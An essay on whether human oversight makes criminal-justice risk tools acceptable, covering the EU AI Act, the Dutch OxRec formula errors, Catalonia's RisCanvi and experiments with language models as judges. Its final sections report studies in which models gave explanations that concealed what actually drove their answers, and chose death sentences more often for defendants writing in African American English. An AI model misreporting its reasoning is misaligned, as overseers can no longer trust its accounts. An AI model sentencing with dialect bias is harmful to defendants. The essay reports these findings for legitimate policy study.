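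Most of the European Union AI Act's rules for courts don't apply yet, but since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned some systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that the ban doesn't cover a tool that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Such a tool counts as high-risk instead.

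The EU's AI Act classifies systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The Act mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act's preamble states that humans must make the final decision in court.

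These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already in use by then generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Dutch inspectors, writing before the amendment, put the separate deadline for public authorities at August 2030. An offender sentenced in Amsterdam or Barcelona today therefore can't rely on most of the Act's oversight rules.

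Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't take a product out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a human to be involved. For crime prediction, though, human involvement can determine whether a tool is high-risk or forbidden.

### Does oversight just make bad tools acceptable?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, which is to spot and correct a tool's mistakes. The policies still reassure people that somebody is checking, so agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise have had trouble defending. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval,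 before it uses the tool.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to deal with a confusing situation.

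A judge has more power over a risk score than those pilots had over their aircraft, because she can ignore it. But she may understand no better than they did why the machine has gone wrong. A probation officer has to fill in the instrument and defend the result, which is a weaker position than either Green or Elish would want.

### The Dutch formulas

The Dutch probation service is an unusually good test of both arguments. It advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders, and its staff had to complete OxRec, an instrument developed at Oxford University, for every piece of advice. OxRec uses facts such as age, sex and drug use to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The percentage and the risk band went automatically into the report, where the judge could see them.

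For *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security read the program code for OxRec. The inspectors found that the service had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who weren't in prison. It had also entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. Both errors dated from 2018, when the service adopted OxRec. The software also treated everybody as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low.

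The inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through a faulty and a corrected version of OxRec, and compared the risk bands:

| Band given by the faulty version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are shares of possible combinations of answers, and some combinations must be much more common among real people than others, so the true share of offenders with the wrong band could be higher or lower than 21%. "Correct" means only that the band matched the one OxRec's designers intended. The designers had fitted the weights to Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the instrument ranked Dutch offenders less well, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

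Throughout these years, a human made the final assessment in every case. Officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, and their conclusion differed from its band 22% of the time. Even so, the faults stayed in place until the inspectors looked at the code in 2025.

An officer could hardly have found these errors. She saw one person at a time, and a 34% chance of reoffending looks no more suspicious than 39%. The software didn't show her how much each fact had added. Someone comparing thousands of scores with what happened to the offenders might have noticed that prisoners were doing worse than predicted, but the service had no regular programme for checking. Human oversight of single cases can catch an error such as a cousin's conviction, but it is a poor way to find a swapped formula, which supports Green's view that institutions have to do the checking.

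The service had also given officers reasons to distrust themselves. In a training podcast, it told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It suggested that officers who thought someone was medium risk when OxRec rated him low check whether the percentage was only a point or two from the medium band, and adjust their judgement to fit. For reoffending in general, the faults typically shifted the percentage by about five points, so a difference of a point or two meant very little. Officers who hear such advice often enough may well make the change in values that Re and Solow-Niederman predicted.

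The inspectors interviewed five officers, some of whom said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, or that they had to think and explain less because of it. It could be decisive in doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their conclusions fully and could certainly disagree with it. The 78% agreement between officers and OxRec doesn't show which group was right, because both draw on the offender's record and would often agree even if the officers judged independently. The similar figures for disagreements (22%) and wrong bands (21%) don't show that officers caught the errors, because nobody knows whether they disagreed in the right cases.

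The inspectors thought that OxRec looked at first sight like a banned system, since it predicts crime by profiling. It fell outside the ban because an officer made the final assessment, but the same inspectors doubted that the officer's role was always meaningful. This is very close to what Green describes, where weak oversight provides the legal reason for using the tool.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers OxRec. The probation service said that OxRec wasn't AI because it doesn't keep learning while in use. The inspectors replied that the Act doesn't require this, and that OxRec's designers had derived its weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They concluded that three instruments for sex offenders, including Static-99R, were not AI because people had devised the scoring rules. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the inspectors'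 reasoning persuasive at first sight but not conclusive. OxRec uses a statistical method from the 1970s, in which people choose the facts and the computer only works out how much each one counts. An offender's right to meaningful oversight could therefore depend on how an instrument's scoring was developed, even though this makes no difference to him.

### Nobody can say who was harmed

The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectors' findings became public. In its reply to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the justice ministry regrets the errors but adds that nobody can now establish whether they led to different advice, let alone different sentences. Advice always rests on a human judgement, which no one can reconstruct afterwards.

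That is probably true, and it shows a drawback of keeping a human decision-maker that offenders seldom hear about. If OxRec scores alone had determined the advice, officials could have rerun the corrected formula and listed everyone whose result changed. Because a human decided what to advise after seeing the score, a man placed in the wrong risk band can't prove that the error affected him.

Elish's argument fits this case only in part. The ministry didn't blame individual officers, and one reason it gave for the pause was to spare them from defending the tool. Their involvement still made responsibility harder to trace, even though no one was made a scapegoat. During the pause, officers assess people without OxRec and have a colleague check their work. The service hopes to bring OxRec back after fixing it.

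### Catalonia's prisons

Catalonia uses RisCanvi on prisoners, so the evidence from there concerns parole and leave, not sentencing. Euronews (2024) reports that the instrument rates each prisoner on 43 risk factors, such as education, past violence and addiction, and that an audit put the number of people directly affected at about 7,713 as of 2022. Officials make the final assessment and can disagree with the result, but they seem to agree in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they departed from the result in only 3.2% of cases.

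That rate is far lower than the Dutch officers' 22%, and looks like automation bias. It might also mean that Catalan staff disagree earlier, by changing their answers until the result looks right, as Hannah-Moffat and others have found elsewhere. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and a defensive culture in the civil service lead professionals to set aside their own judgement, and that the AI Act's duty of human oversight is ineffective in practice.

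Overriding risk scores more often wouldn't necessarily help prisoners. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the Catalan instrument, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to give more lenient assessments. If so, officials who relied more on their own judgement might keep more people in prison. Whether human oversight protects prisoners therefore depends partly on whether officials are harsher than the instrument.

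An override in the offender's favour may not protect him if the original score stays on file. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and explained why in writing, and prosecutors then used the original score to oppose release. They did so even though a professional had examined each prisoner's case, as a human in the loop is supposed to do.

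Professionals seem to want something between full automation and no tool. In focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), they could not foresee using a fully automated system, but saw value in an algorithm for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases.

### What real oversight would take

The simplest improvement would be for officers to record their own assessment before seeing the risk score, and judges could do the same with a provisional sentence. Dutch officers saw the score immediately before the software asked for their conclusion, which makes anchoring more likely. Changing the order would add almost no work and would preserve the evidence that the ministry says nobody can reconstruct.

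The decision-maker also needs to see the answers behind the score, how much each one added, and what the instrument leaves out. An officer who knew that OxRec ignored psychosis could have allowed for it. COMPAS's formula is secret, so she can't see how much each answer added. The offender and his lawyer need the same information, since he is the most likely to notice a mistake about his own life.

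Written reasons help only if an officer must give them whether she accepts a risk score or departs from it. If only disagreement requires an explanation, a busy officer will tend to agree. When she accepts a score, she should have to say in a sentence or two why it fits this person. She also needs some protection in case an offender commits another crime after she departs from a high score. Otherwise, she will have a formal power to depart that she can't use in practice. If she replaces a score for good reasons, anyone who passes on the old score should include those reasons.

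Spending another half hour on each of the 43,500 Dutch assessments would take about 21,750 hours a year, roughly the work of 14 full-time officers. That isn't much for a national service, but agencies often buy tools to save time. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) sensibly treats an agency's capacity for oversight as one factor in how it should assess a tool. An agency that can't spare the half hour shouldn't count on the human decision-maker to catch many errors.

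Someone outside the case has to audit officials' overrides of the risk score. An auditor could compare how often each official departs from the score, in which direction, for which kinds of offender, and what happened afterwards. The agency could also include a few invented files with obviously wrong scores to see which officials notice. A very low rate of departure would be a warning that officials may be accepting scores without checking them. But there is no correct rate to aim for, since an official who overrides a good instrument half the time may do more harm than one who never overrides it.

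### When the machine can read the whole file

Human judges have so far had one clear advantage in being able to read the whole file. A large language model can read it too, along with a transcript of the hearing. If the file says that a burglar's brother planned his crimes and has since died, the model can take that into account without needing a form with a box for it.

This weakens Binns's argument that an algorithm must treat two people alike when their recorded facts are the same, because hardly any two offenders have the same file. The judge's private information is then only what nobody wrote down, such as a look between the offender and his wife, and much of that may be noise. But a model that can use what is written about the brother may still misestimate how much his death lowers the risk, and so may the judge. In the Wisconsin bail trial, a language model working alone did worse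 than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since.

The best-known comparison with judges dates from 2025, when the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal of a war crimes conviction that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the file differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent made little difference to them, whereas GPT-4o was influenced by precedent and little affected by sympathy. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist, and none of the instructions they tried made it decide more like the judges.

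The experiment doesn't show that a model would be a merciless sentencer. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether a conviction was legally sound, so the model was arguably right to ignore it. Sentencing law, however, often directs judges to consider remorse, illness and hardship. A model that follows the law closely might give these factors considerable weight, and might do so more evenly than judges, who are moved by some people's stories and not by others'.

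Posner and Saran later repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using a case about which state's law applied to a car accident. The model applied the correct law every time, while the human judges did so only about half the time. Most decisions in criminal sentencing, however, have no correct answer of this kind. Newer models have also since overtaken those used in both experiments.

A 2024 experiment by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues was closer to sentencing and gave a more worrying result. Language models chose between life imprisonment and death for imaginary murderers. The only information they had about each defendant was a short text he had written, in either African American English or standard American English. They chose death for about 28% of the first group and 23% of the second, though nobody had mentioned race. Allocution is supposed to add the offender's own words, but here using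 African American English counted against him. The models were older and the task was artificial, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But a court would need to run the same kind of test before it let any model read what offenders say.

Researchers could give a current model the twenty real files from the 1974 study by Partridge and Eldridge, many times each, and see whether its sentences varied less than those of the fifty judges. They could then alter one detail, such as the offender's dialect or a husband with four months to live, and see what changed. Even if the model were very consistent, any prejudice it had would affect everyone sentenced in the state, not just the people in one judge's courtroom, much as the swapped formulas did in the Netherlands.

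### What a model still can't do for the offender

Accuracy is now the weakest reason for keeping a human decision-maker, because a model given the whole file might catch more errors than the judge does, including her own. This suggests reversing the usual order. The judge would remain responsible for the sentence, but she would decide and write her reasons before the model checked them. The model could then flag, for example, that she had relied on a conviction quashed on appeal, or that her sentence was twice the usual one.

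Reasons are a harder case, because a model can produce pages of them in seconds. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, objects that nobody can expose a commercial model's reasoning or argue against it on appeal, and that the owner can secretly adjust the model. A court could address the secret adjustments by requiring a fixed version and recording every input. The objection about hidden reasoning is more serious. In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice examples in which the answer was always A. The models began choosing A more often, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Judges give misleading reasons too, but a judge can at least be asked on the record what influenced her, and can face consequences for lying.

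A hearing before a model might be unhurried and thorough, and an offender could challenge each point in turn, but it is uncertain whether he would feel that anyone had heard him. The defendants Burger-Caplan interviewed mainly wanted shorter sentences, and some would presumably accept being sentenced by a machine if it gave them less time. Others may want the person with power over them to have listened, and a better machine would not give them that.

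Responsibility is a clearer reason to keep a human decision-maker, since a model can't be voted out, disciplined or ashamed of what it did. A legislature could take responsibility for the whole system instead, as it already does when it sets mandatory sentences. But many defenders of individualised sentencing object to mandatory sentences precisely because legislators never meet the people sentenced. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument also still supports keeping a human decision-maker, because a model can't be sent to prison under the law it applies.

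If mercy has to be a person's choice not to insist on the full punishment, a model can't show it, however lenient its sentences are. That gives the bookkeeper with the dying husband a reason to want a human judge, but having one helps her only if the judge reads her file, has time to think about it, and doesn't simply sign the sentence a model drafted.
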